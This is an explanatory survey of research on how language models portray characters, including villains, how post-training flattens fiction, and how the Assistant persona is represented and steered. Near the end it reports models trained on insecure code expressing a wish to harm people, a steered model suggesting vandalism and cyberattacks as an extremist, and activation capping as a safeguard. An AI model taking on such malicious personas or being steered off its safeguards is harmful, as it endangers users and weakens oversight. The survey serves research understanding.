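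Five open-weight models, ranging from 8 billion to several hundred billion weights, played the characters in two tests. In PersonaGym, the model answers single interview questions in character and receives a score from 1 to 5. In CoSER's test, a model plays three characters in a scene of 18 turns. GPT-4o judged both tests. For each feature of the profile, the table shows how much the score changed, as a range across the five models.

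| Change | Interview | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Invented character instead of famous | −0.07 to +0.01 | +1.7 to +4.5 |
| Continuous prose instead of fields | −0.07 to +0.01 | −2.5 to +1.5 |
| Immoral character instead of moral | −0.35 to −0.20 | −9.2 to −5.9 |

Only immorality lowered the scores of every model in both tests. The format of the profile made little difference, raising scores in some cases and lowering them in others.

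The effect of fame is less clear than Jun and colleagues suggest when they call it negligible. In the scenes, all five models did better with invented characters, although the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek V3.2. That would fit Kirilloff and Carroll's suspicion that other people's versions of a famous character mislead the model. Human raters, who marked a sample of scenes by two of the models, found no consistent difference. The first version of the paper concluded instead that fame gave a character an advantage at the start of a conversation.

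These profiles averaged about 590 words. With only the prompt "be Sherlock Holmes", a model has to rely entirely on its training, so the character's fame should matter much more than it does with a long profile.

Both tests complicate the comparison between moral and immoral characters. One of PersonaGym's five criteria is the control of toxic language, so a villain played faithfully may lose marks. In CoSER's test, a scene counted as immoral if at least two of its three characters were immoral, and as moral otherwise. Some "moral" scenes therefore included an immoral character, so the measured gap is probably smaller than it would be between wholly moral and wholly immoral casts.

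### Making a good character bad

Jun and colleagues then checked that the scores depended on the characters' morality and not on something else about them. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 reverse the moral content of each profile while keeping the character's name, age, origin and appearance, and the profile's length and style.

Rewriting good characters as immoral lowered Qwen3-235B's scene scores from 38.1 to 15.9, while rewriting immoral characters as good raised them only from 29.7 to 33.1. DeepSeek V3.2 showed the same pattern, losing 19.9 points in the first case and gaining 1.8 in the second. By contrast, swapping the names and other personal details of famous and invented characters changed the scene scores by about one point at most.

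The difference between the large loss and the small gain needs explaining. A good character whom the rewrite had made bad scored far below the characters who were bad to begin with, at 15.9 compared with 29.7. Probably the rewriting itself did some damage, for example by leaving details that no longer fitted together. If immorality costs m points and rewriting costs c points in either direction, the Qwen results give

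m + c = 22.17

m − c = 3.47

so m is about 12.8 and c about 9.4. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 10.8 and 9.1. On this assumption, morality still matters a great deal, but rewriting accounts for almost half of the most dramatic figures.

The researchers also changed one field of the profile at a time. Giving a good character an immoral goal lowered the scene score by 12.1 for Qwen and 14.7 for DeepSeek. Jun and colleagues see this as the cleanest evidence because nothing else changed. But the new goal can contradict the rest of the profile, as when a kind, patient doctor now wants to poison the town, and a model may do badly with the contradiction as well as with the immorality. The reverse change supports this reading, since giving an immoral character a good goal raised the score by only 0.3 for Qwen and 1.2 for DeepSeek.

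### Before and after preference training

None of this shows that training causes the difficulty. Villains could simply be harder to write, because a schemer has to want one thing and say another. To test the role of training, Jun and colleagues used OLMo 3.1, a model whose developers release versions from several stages of post-training. They compared the version trained only on worked examples with one that had also received preference training through direct preference optimisation. This method uses pairs of answers to train the model to make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so.

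| Score in scenes | Moral, before | Moral, after | Immoral, before | Immoral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 10.8 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Character fidelity | 15.9 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| Story quality | 32.5 | 46.1 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| Average | 19.7 | 25.4 | 15.4 | 17.8 |

Jun and colleagues report that the gap between the averages widened from 4.53 to 7.63, although their own averages give 4.33 rather than 4.53. In the separate scores, preference training raised story quality by more than 13 points whether the characters were moral or immoral. But it almost halved the fidelity of the immoral characters, while that of the moral ones rose slightly.

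This is the most direct evidence so far that preference training can worsen a model's portrayal of a character, because the two versions come from the same model and played the same roles. A later stage of reinforcement learning, on tasks with checkable answers, raised scores overall but left a gap of 6.53.

Preference training isn't the only cause, since more than half of the final gap existed before it began. Some of that earlier gap could have come from the first stage of training, whose worked examples already teach a model to answer like an assistant, but the researchers didn't test the base model to check. They acknowledge that immoral profiles also contain more conflict, manipulation and harm, which could make them harder to play regardless of training. For character fidelity alone, the gap before preference training was only 2.4 and not statistically significant, so most of the loss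 of fidelity seems to come later.

The experiment covers only one family of models. Its significance tests apply to the gap at each stage, not to the widening between stages, so the exact size of that widening is somewhat uncertain.

### Motives suffer more than traits

Jun and colleagues next looked for the parts of a character's profile where immorality lowers scene scores the most. They had each part rated separately as moral or immoral, then tracked how the scores changed as the number of characters rated immoral on that part rose from none to three.

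The scores stayed fairly steady for personality traits such as extraversion and openness. They fell most steeply for motives, especially the character's goals and moral principles. Abilities and relationships were in between. A model can apparently make a villain talkative or nervous without much trouble, but has more difficulty giving him a villain's motives.

This narrows the claim that personality is hard to imitate. Models did well here at imitating temperament, which is also part of personality. They struggled mainly with values and motives, and the scores for moral characters suggest they struggled much less when those values and motives were decent.

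The comparison between fields isn't entirely fair, though. A writer can make a goal as evil as they like, but it's hard to say what an immoral level of extraversion would be. The traits may have been steadier partly because their immoral versions were less immoral.

The finding also helps explain why imitations can do so well on personality questionnaires. The Big Five traits are mostly ones that a model can still reproduce after training. A model's Moriarty could have the right scores for conscientiousness and emotional stability and still have no real interest in crime.

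### Amplifying the immoral parts of a profile

Jun and colleagues use Moriarty as one of their examples. In his profile, he wants "an unassailable criminal empire", and he wants to stay invisible to the police and eliminate anyone who threatens him. He also has exceptional control over his emotions. The researchers' remedy, which needs no further training, uses a second copy of the profile that omits the immoral fields. Moriarty's second copy leaves out the criminal empire but keeps the self-control.

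The model calculates its scores for the next word with each profile, and the method exaggerates the difference:

new scores = full + α (full − cleaned)

Here α sets the strength of the effect, and the researchers used a value of 1. Suppose Moriarty is deciding whether to pay a witness or silence him. With the full profile, "pay" scores 2.0 and "silence" 1.5 (the numbers in this example are invented). With the cleaned profile, they score 2.5 and 0.5. The new score for "pay" is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and for "silence" it is 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5, so Moriarty now silences the witness.

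In scenes, the method reduced the gap between moral and immoral characters from 6.0 to 4.5 points for Qwen3-8B and from 5.9 to 2.2 for Mistral Small. The fidelity of immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 with Qwen and from 15.8 to 24.4 with Mistral. Moral characters improved with Qwen and lost less than a point with Mistral. An instruction to stay in character raised the average for Qwen's immoral characters by only 0.8 points, compared with 3.7 for the method.

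The full profile had already moved the models' predictions in the right direction, but not far enough, so the problem was not simply a lack of knowledge about what a villain would do. One drawback of the method is that the model has to do its calculations twice for every word. A safety classifier also flagged about twice as many of the immoral characters' lines, though still fewer than 0.7% of them.

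GPT-4o is itself a preference-trained model, so it might mark villains down for their villainy. Jun and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that making the villains worse people raised their scores, whereas such a bias should have lowered them. Human raters also rated the moral characters' scenes higher than the immoral characters' scenes, by 3.2 to 2.7 with Qwen and 3.6 to 3.4 with Mistral on a scale of 1 to 5, though only one person rated each sample.

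This answers that objection well, but it doesn't show that the judge can recognise a well-played villain. The method exaggerates whatever the immoral fields contribute, and a judge that sees the profile might well reward a caricature. For example, a Moriarty who mentions his criminal empire in every speech matches his stated goal, but talking that way would soon expose him to the police.

### Good but disagreeable characters

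Holmes is not a villain, but he is arrogant, often rude, and willing to deceive people. Jun and colleagues divide characters into moral and immoral. Such a character fits neither group, and they name anti-heroes as a limitation of their study. Yi and colleagues' second level, for people who mean well but have faults or use questionable methods, fits him better.

Flawed-but-good characters scored only 0.07 below paragons. Models also seem to have little trouble with arrogance when the character's aims are good. The penalty for the 32 arrogant characters in the flawed-but-good group was 3.02, about the same as for the brave ones (2.99) and lower than for the kind (3.31) or the loyal (3.42). Among egoists and villains, the penalty for arrogant characters was over 3.3.

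If these averages apply to Holmes, a model with a full profile should portray his contempt for the police more easily than his loyalty to Watson or his kindness to Helen Stoner. If training simply made every character nicer, the contempt should be harder to portray. Kindness may be harder because it has to suit the person who receives it. A long speech of sympathy would be kind, but out of character for Holmes.

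These scenes had a detailed profile and plenty of conflict to bring out the arrogance. Everyday requests give Holmes far fewer occasions to be arrogant, and they also speed up persona drift.

Holmes's willingness to deceive an innocent person is the harder test for a model. In "Charles Augustus Milverton", he is trying to rescue a woman from blackmail, so he disguises himself as a plumber and gets engaged to the blackmailer's housemaid to learn about the house. Watson is shocked that he would treat the housemaid this way, and Holmes answers that a rival will win her as soon as he is gone.

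Yi and colleagues' test set includes only six flawed-but-good characters described as manipulative. The penalty for these characters was 3.06, well below the 3.42 for manipulative egoists, but six characters are too few to be conclusive. Jun and colleagues' results also suggest that a good goal should help. But the models in *ANIMASK* made characters act more cautiously than the original authors did, and a cautious Holmes might get into the house without involving the housemaid. An experiment could separate the effects of goals and caution by keeping Holmes's goals the same and varying only how far he will go to achieve them.

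## One model followed through four stages of training

Preference training almost halved how faithfully OLMo 3.1 played immoral characters. A more familiar complaint about chat models is that even their ordinary fiction is smooth, pleasant and interchangeable. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out when in training this happens. They studied one OLMo model with 32 billion weights at four stages: as a base model, after training on worked examples, after preference training, and finally after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

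Each version had to finish stories written by people. Of these, 3,023 were short stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from workshops in which 28 recruited writers worked from prompts and revised their drafts, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through. Each version wrote five endings from each point, and the researchers compared these with the author's ending.

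This is a test of imitation, because the prompt for the three post-trained versions included the instruction to "Maintain the same tone, style, and narrative voice throughout". The models also had at least 40% of the story to learn that voice from. The base model was given only the story so far to continue.

### Theme, emotion and style at each stage

To measure theme, Li and colleagues used an embedding that represents what each sentence is about, and calculated the distance, or jump, from each sentence to the next. They then measured how uneven the jumps were:

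unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps / average jump

Jumps of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 have an unevenness of 0.1, and jumps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 have an unevenness of 0.2. An author who keeps the story in one kitchen for a page and then skips ten years scores high, while one who changes the subject slightly with every sentence scores low.

A classifier gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels. The researchers grouped anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as conflict, and surprise, curiosity, confusion and realization as another group. They used a style embedding to measure how much the endings differed from one another in style, with the value for human endings set to 1. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

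| Who wrote the ending | Unevenness of theme | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Neutral | Spread of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.104 | 20% | 21% | 29% | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 47% | 33% | 13% | 6.03 |
| After worked examples | 0.089 | 11% | 26% | 35% | 0.84 |
| After preference training | 0.081 | 8% | 14% | 43% | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 8% | 13% | 45% | 0.52 |

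The unevenness of theme was 8% below the authors' level in the base model, 15% below after training on worked examples and 22% below after preference training. The final model's average jump in subject is slightly larger than the authors', but its jumps are more alike in size. Shuffling the sentences lowered the unevenness by 0.023 for the authors and only 0.005 for the final model, so the authors' rhythm depended much more on sentence order.

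The base model wrote far more conflict and surprise than the authors, and the final model wrote far less. Most of the drop below the human level happened during preference training. Conflict and surprise together made up 41% of the authors' sentences, 37% of the model's after training on worked examples, and 22% after preference training.

Not every emotion faded. Sadness and fear are slightly more common in the final model's prose than in the authors' endings, and warmth is slightly less common, so the prose is not especially cheerful. It mainly lacks annoyance, disapproval and curiosity. Holmes would be hard to imitate without these, since lines like "You see, but you do not observe" express disapproval.

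One of the researchers' examples comes from a workshop story about a painter who wakes after a painted room has seemed to become part of ordinary life. In the human author's version, he smells bacon and realises that Paul must be making breakfast. The base model writes that something is terribly wrong. In the final model's version, he "sat up slowly, joints creaking, but felt strangely refreshed".

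A model's style may look narrow only because one model is being compared with hundreds of authors, which was a problem with O'Sullivan's clusters of stories. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the five endings that each version of the model wrote for the same opening. The spread among those endings fell to 83% of the base model's level after training on worked examples and to 37% after preference training, so the model had narrowed relative to its own earlier range.

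The emotion classifier sorted test sentences into four broad groups and matched the reference labels for only about two-thirds of them. The researchers' simulations suggest that such errors shrink the gap between the authors and the model, so the errors probably didn't create it. The lack of readers in the study is a more serious limitation, because an ending with even jumps and few angry sentences may or may not feel flat to someone reading it.

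### Three kinds of fiction become one

The human stories differed a great deal between collections, especially in style. To measure such differences, Li and colleagues compared how similar sentences are within each collection with how similar they are across the two:

difference = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If sentences have an average similarity of 0.8 within one collection, 0.9 within the other and 0.6 between the two, the difference is 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.5. Two collections in the same style would have a difference of about zero.

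The final model ended different kinds of stories in much the same way. The largest difference between any two human collections was 0.61, but between the model's endings for the same collections it was 0.01, about 98% less. The gap between collections in the share of conflict and surprise shrank by 81%, and the gap in thematic unevenness by 62%.

That manner is closer to the ordinary fiction of the workshop and StoryStar than to the professional fiction of *The New Yorker*. With post-training, the model's difference in style from the original authors rose from 0.25 to 0.52 for *The New Yorker* but fell from 0.09 to 0.02 for the workshop stories. The final model's share of conflict and surprise was 20 percentage points below the authors' for *The New Yorker*, 7 points below for the workshop stories and 6 points below for StoryStar.

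The loss of thematic unevenness doesn't follow this pattern, because it was about as large for StoryStar as for *The New Yorker*. *The New Yorker* is one magazine with its own editorial taste, so the results may not apply to all literary fiction.

Li and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. In all three families, and for every collection, the post-trained model's themes were less uneven than those of the base model and the human authors. Emotion also fell from the base model's level every time, but not clearly below the human level. The share of conflict and surprise ended within about two points of the human level for *The New Yorker* and stayed above it for the other two collections. The even rhythm therefore seems general, while the muted emotion may be partly peculiar to OLMo.

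### Why training might favour the familiar

Li and colleagues show where the model's prose changes but not why. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a cause they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found in many settings that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this preference, they will favour the more conventional of two equally good answers, and a model trained on their choices will learn to be conventional.

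The mathematics shows how a slight preference can have a large effect. Let p be the probability that the base model gives to a text. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward for the text is

reward = quality + α ln p

where α measures how strongly raters favour familiar text. If α is zero, they care only about quality.

Preference training doesn't simply maximise the reward, because a model that did so might drift into nonsense that happens to score well. The training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If q is the new probability of a text, the aim is to make this as large as possible:

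average reward − β × average of ln(q / p)

The average of ln(q / p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the new model and the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one text to another gains nothing, so reward − β ln(q / p) must be the same for every text. Rearranging gives

q ∝ p × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. For texts of equal quality, only the bonus for familiarity matters. Since e^(α ln p / β) equals p^(α/β), the result is

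q ∝ p × p^(α/β) = p^(1 + α/β)

When α is positive, training therefore raises the original probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely texts to likely ones.

Suppose a story could continue in three equally good ways, and the base model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α equals β, the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. If the penalty is weaker, with β a third of α, the power is 4 and the probabilities become about 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%.

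A distinctive voice depends on options like the one at 10%, because a choice that most writers would make doesn't identify anyone. In a passage with ten independent choices of this kind, the base model would take the rarest option at least once about 65% of the time. After squaring, that falls to about 20%. Raters can cause this drop without disliking the unusual option, if they slightly prefer the usual one when they can't otherwise decide.

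### How much typicality explains

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption about raters on HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had scored for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness scores, people tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, both clearly above zero.

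This supports the idea of a bias, but it doesn't show how much the bias affects fiction. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more probable, so the raters may have been rewarding quality. Most of the answers also weren't stories, and a rater who wants a conventional explanation of tax law may want a surprising poem. The size of the effect also depends on β, so an α of 0.57 isn't enough to determine the power.

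The theory also needs adjusting before it can explain OLMo. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the preference pairs for a smaller model in the same family came largely from automated methods, including some that a GPT model had judged. Human taste could still have reached OLMo indirectly, because the models that helped produce the data had themselves learned from human preferences.

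Model judges might then pass on a preference for predictable writing, and even strengthen it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this in two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each stage of training write and judge very short stories. The stories became more predictable after post-training. Measured with an unrelated model, they were 7 to 9% less surprising per token than the base model's stories for OLMo-2, and 24 to 25% less surprising for Zephyr.

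Post-training hardly changed how the models judged stories. When they were asked which of two stories was better, no model's preference for the more predictable one grew by more than an estimated one percentage point, although the data could not rule out growth of about five points for the most different pairs. So training that makes a model write more predictably doesn't seem to make it favor predictable stories more as a judge, at least in small models. The models may already have had some preference for predictable stories before post-training.

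The timing is also a problem for the theory, because much of the sameness appears before preference training starts. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion weights. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on worked examples, and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of that loss happened before preference training. Typicality bias is probably one cause of generic prose, but it can't be the only one.

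### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Sharpening should make a model repeat whatever it already favoured, and some repetition in model fiction is easy to see. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, five versions of the request "Write a story", sending each version to each model a thousand times. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% of the stories, "keeper" in 48% and the name Elias in 27%. The names Mara and Elara were also common. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

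The name Elias is about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in recent English novels, so the models' overuse of the name didn't come from published fiction. Hamilton and Mimno searched the released training data of OLMo 3. The 11 words were rare in the web text used to train the base model. They were more common in the stories used for post-training, and the share of stories containing at least one of them rose at each stage, from 3.0% in the worked examples to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning.

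*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes this as tracing the pattern to its source. Hamilton and Mimno are more cautious, because only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the words. If the model copied the frequencies in its training data, Elias would rarely appear. Many of the other stories were fan fiction or contained adult material. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from both, leaving the lighthouse as a safe choice, but they haven't tested this.

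Another possible explanation is that these words gained a lot from appearing in a few preferred stories and hardly any rejected ones. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred stories in each pair, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happened.

The output also depends on the request. "Write a story" doesn't specify a character or setting, while a request for a Holmes story will get Baker Street. But the experiment shows the model's defaults when a prompt leaves choices open, and even a detailed request for an imitation leaves many open.

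### Asking for several answers at once

If a model has learned to give the most typical answer to a request, a different request might bring out more variety. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five answers and the probability of each. The most typical joke about coffee is one particular joke, but a typical set of five contains different jokes. The user can also ask for answers with probabilities below 10%.

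This made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those the model wrote when asked for one at a time. In one test, the model had to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye". When asked directly, it wrote three times about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

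People noticed the difference as well. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of poems 2.39 on average with the new prompt and 1.90 without it. For jokes, the averages were 3.01 and 1.83, but asking for a list of jokes scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, and sometimes worse. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting the model see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, and little from the probabilities.

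The remedy shows that post-training doesn't erase the less typical options. After preference training, Tülu 3 kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety with this prompt, compared with a quarter when asked directly. But Zhang and colleagues measured the variety and quality of the texts, not how closely they resembled a particular author's, and five different continuations could all be unlike Hemingway.

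### Whether the sameness was already there

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models learn their favourite answers in pretraining, the initial training on ordinary text, and that post-training only reveals and strengthens them. They asked three base models to complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama 3.1 gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. But when they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. OLMo 3 called time a thief in 85% of its answers, and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

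Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach Llama new metaphors with worked examples. When a small training set included one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not use it and still compared time to a river in 48% of cases. An example of a metaphor the model already tended to use made that metaphor much more frequent. The model used the sandwich metaphor only when the training set repeated it five to seven times.

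The base model can evidently already write in this manner when given the four words of help. It may have learned the manner partly from chat models, whose answers now appear on many web pages. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which needed the least prompting. Their main experiments covered only five topics and models with seven or eight billion weights. Time also has stock metaphors that most English speakers could supply, whereas the ending of a *New Yorker* story does not.

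Their argument is compatible with part of Zhang and colleagues' theory, since raising probabilities to a power also strengthens preferences the base model already has. The disagreement is about the cause. Fortier and colleagues found that answers to 100 open-ended questions were already very similar after training on worked examples, and that preference training added only a little. Most of the change therefore happened before raters' preferences could have caused it.

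The stage at which variety disappears seems to depend on the training data. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of OLMo 3 with seven billion weights. One learned from the worked solutions of just two other models and lost 62% of the base model's variety at that stage, then another 4% in preference training. The other learned from more varied examples and lost 38% and then 23%. Both ended up with little more than a third of the original variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that some models instead produce answers that are too varied.

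The base model's 8% shortfall in thematic unevenness adds only weak evidence that the sameness begins in pretraining. The base model matched or exceeded the authors on the other two collections. For *The New Yorker*, it almost matched them when writing the last 60% of a story (0.106 against 0.107), and fell well short only near the end (0.075 against 0.100 for the last tenth). Nearly all of the shortfall disappeared when Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instruction as the other models, in plain text.

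That instruction affected style very differently, cutting the spread of the base model's *New Yorker* endings from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7. This supports Fortier and colleagues' view that a request alone can narrow a base model's writing. But preference training reduced the spread further, to about 0.34 times the human level, and the instruction made little difference to style in the other two collections.

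Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, also finds an unnatural style in base models. The paper compares how often models and human texts use 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". The base models differed from human text by more than 10% on 15 to 20 of the features, and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as people do. Across four pairs of base and post-trained models, overall deviation from human text did not differ significantly between the two versions, and Mahapatra concludes that preference training doesn't increase it.

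Four pairs are too few to support that conclusion, because such a small test could easily miss a real effect. The average deviation more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and in one it rose to 13 times the base model's level. Some of the base models' deviation may also come from the prompts, because a model asked to explain things will use more headings and fewer semicolons than appear in a collection that includes novels.

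A direct comparison of base and post-trained models suggests that post-training changes their prose a great deal. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Anand, Singh and colleagues had both kinds of model continue the same human-written openings from fiction, news, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations about as long as the original. The detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations as machine-written and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. The base models' text also shared longer runs of words with a large collection of human writing.

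Detectors mostly have to catch chat models, so they may be bad at recognising base models. The 9.2% doesn't mean the other continuations would pass as the work of a good writer. But the comparison shows that the manner people recognise as AI writing is largely absent when a base model continues human prose. Fortier and colleagues may be right that a base model can produce this manner on request, but that it becomes the default only after post-training.

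### What a base model cannot do

The base model's results for *The New Yorker* suggest that it is not the better imitator of a distinctive voice. The magazine's authors averaged about 16 words per sentence, and the base model averaged about 41. Nearly half of its sentences expressed conflict, more than twice the authors' share, and its style varied six times as much as theirs. Its average style was fairly close to the human one only because it deviated in so many different directions. The settings may explain some of this, because Li and colleagues had all the models choose unlikely words more often than their own probabilities implied, and a base model is more likely to drift when that happens.

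Anand and colleagues had to screen out incoherent base-model text to make a fair comparison. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training reduced the variety of OLMo 3's stories by about 63%, but that a model judge preferred the post-trained stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge was a chat model and may have favored prose like its own, though a margin that large probably reflects a real difference in coherence.

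Variety alone didn't make the stories better. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo 3 that had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without worked examples or preference training. These versions kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. A writer also needs to set a scene, keep to it and finish it, and reinforcement learning alone had not made the model better at this.

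Control and a distinctive voice may be compatible. The copies of GPT-4o whose writing readers preferred to that of trained writers had already been through post-training when they were fine-tuned on one author's books.

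## The assistant's own character and its pull on other roles

Training that favours typical text could make a model's prose generic even if the model had no character of its own. Another explanation is that a chat model is already playing a role, the assistant, and that this role competes with any other it is asked to play, such as Sherlock Holmes.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that role-play is a useful way to understand what language models do. A January 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten said that ChatGPT, after its training, "only ever simulates one character", a helpful, harmless and honest Assistant. In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described this Assistant as a fictional character whom nobody had properly defined, so that a model has to fill the gaps with patterns from its training text.

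### How training selects a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), turns the idea into a theory of post-training. In this theory, a base model learns to continue text by and about all kinds of people, which requires modeling what each of them wants and believes. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

Under the theory, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would have written it. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, the models began to express a wish to harm people. Somebody who secretly plants flaws in code is probably malicious in other ways, so the training seems to have selected a malicious character. The same training didn't have this effect when the requests were explicitly for insecure code, since a helpful person might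 well supply it.

In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, a user offers to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model will solve a probability problem about dice, and if it lands tails, it will write a script for poisoning a city's water. The user's message stops at "it came up", and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. This preference appeared across many versions of the experiment, but not in the base model. The Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote as the user, and they could affect what it writes as Holmes in the same way.

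A chat model doesn't always write as the Assistant, though. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text with the closing lines of a computer file, as a base model might.

So a chat model playing Holmes might drop the Assistant altogether or have the Assistant act the part. Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors, who set their own goals aside, from unfaithful ones, such as one who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. They raise this about hidden characters who might be acting the Assistant, but the distinction applies equally well to an Assistant acting Holmes, which would be unfaithful if it had him explain the eclipse.

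### The Assistant among 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for how the Assistant character is represented inside three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer of a model computes thousands of numbers, called activations. If we treat these as coordinates, every reply is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is like north on a map. Two towns may differ in many ways, but we can still measure how much further north one is.

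The researchers drew up 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and ghost, and wrote five prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions with each prompt, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 replies per role. It also answered the questions without a role. A model judge removed replies in which the model had not taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the middle layer's activations over the remaining replies to get a single point for each role.

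They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. In all three models, that direction ran from roles like the Assistant to roles very unlike it:

| Model | Roles near the Assistant's end | Roles at the far end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, trickster, bard |
| Qwen 3 32B | evaluator, examiner, reviewer | bohemian, wanderer, trickster |
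| Llama 3.3 70B | interpreter, tutor, evaluator | ghost, hermit, wraith |

The roles fell in nearly the same order along this direction in each model, with correlations above 0.92. The model's default character, the Assistant, lay almost at one end of it, but nearer the middle of the next nine most important directions. In these models' representations, the largest difference between roles is therefore how much they resemble the Assistant.

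For their other experiments, Lu and colleagues calculated the direction more simply:

axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations in the roles

A reply's position along the axis is then

position = (h · axis) / length of the axis

where h is the reply's activations. Suppose there were only two activations, with an average of (5, 1) for the Assistant and (1, 4) for the roles. The axis would be (4, −3), which has length 5. A consultant's reply at (4, 2) has a position of (16 − 6) / 5 = 2, and a pirate's reply at (2, 6) has a position of (8 − 18) / 5 = −2.

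Holmes was not among the roles, and he would be hard to place. He is an analyst and an examiner, but he also loves a dramatic entrance and keeps his conclusions to himself. In Qwen, the traits "dramatic" and "enigmatic" lie towards the end far from the Assistant. A model pulled towards the Assistant might keep Holmes's method but lose his theatricality.

### Moving a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the models' activations. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, because models usually accept these while keeping their own identity. When the prompt made Qwen an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo.

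When pushed harder away from the Assistant, Llama and Gemma shifted to a mystical, theatrical manner rather than playing an economist more convincingly. Weakening the Assistant evidently makes a model more likely to take on another character but doesn't determine which one.

Pushing the other way, towards the Assistant, made characters milder. Llama, prompted to play a violent eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. With the push, it suggested boycotts and reports to the regulator. The milder answer is better for safety, which Lu and colleagues were testing, but it portrays an extremist poorly and resembles the overcautious characters in *ANIMASK*. Since only the steering changed, this is fairly direct evidence that a stronger Assistant can soften another role, at least when the role calls for something harmful.

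The axis also exists before post-training. The researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis and had them continue "My job is to". The completions described therapists and consultants more often, and religious callings less often. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human professionals, then added that it is an AI.

Lu and colleagues propose a safeguard called activation capping, which acts only when a reply drifts too far from the Assistant. With an axis of length 1 and a floor τ,

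new h = h + (τ − position) × axis, if the position is below τ

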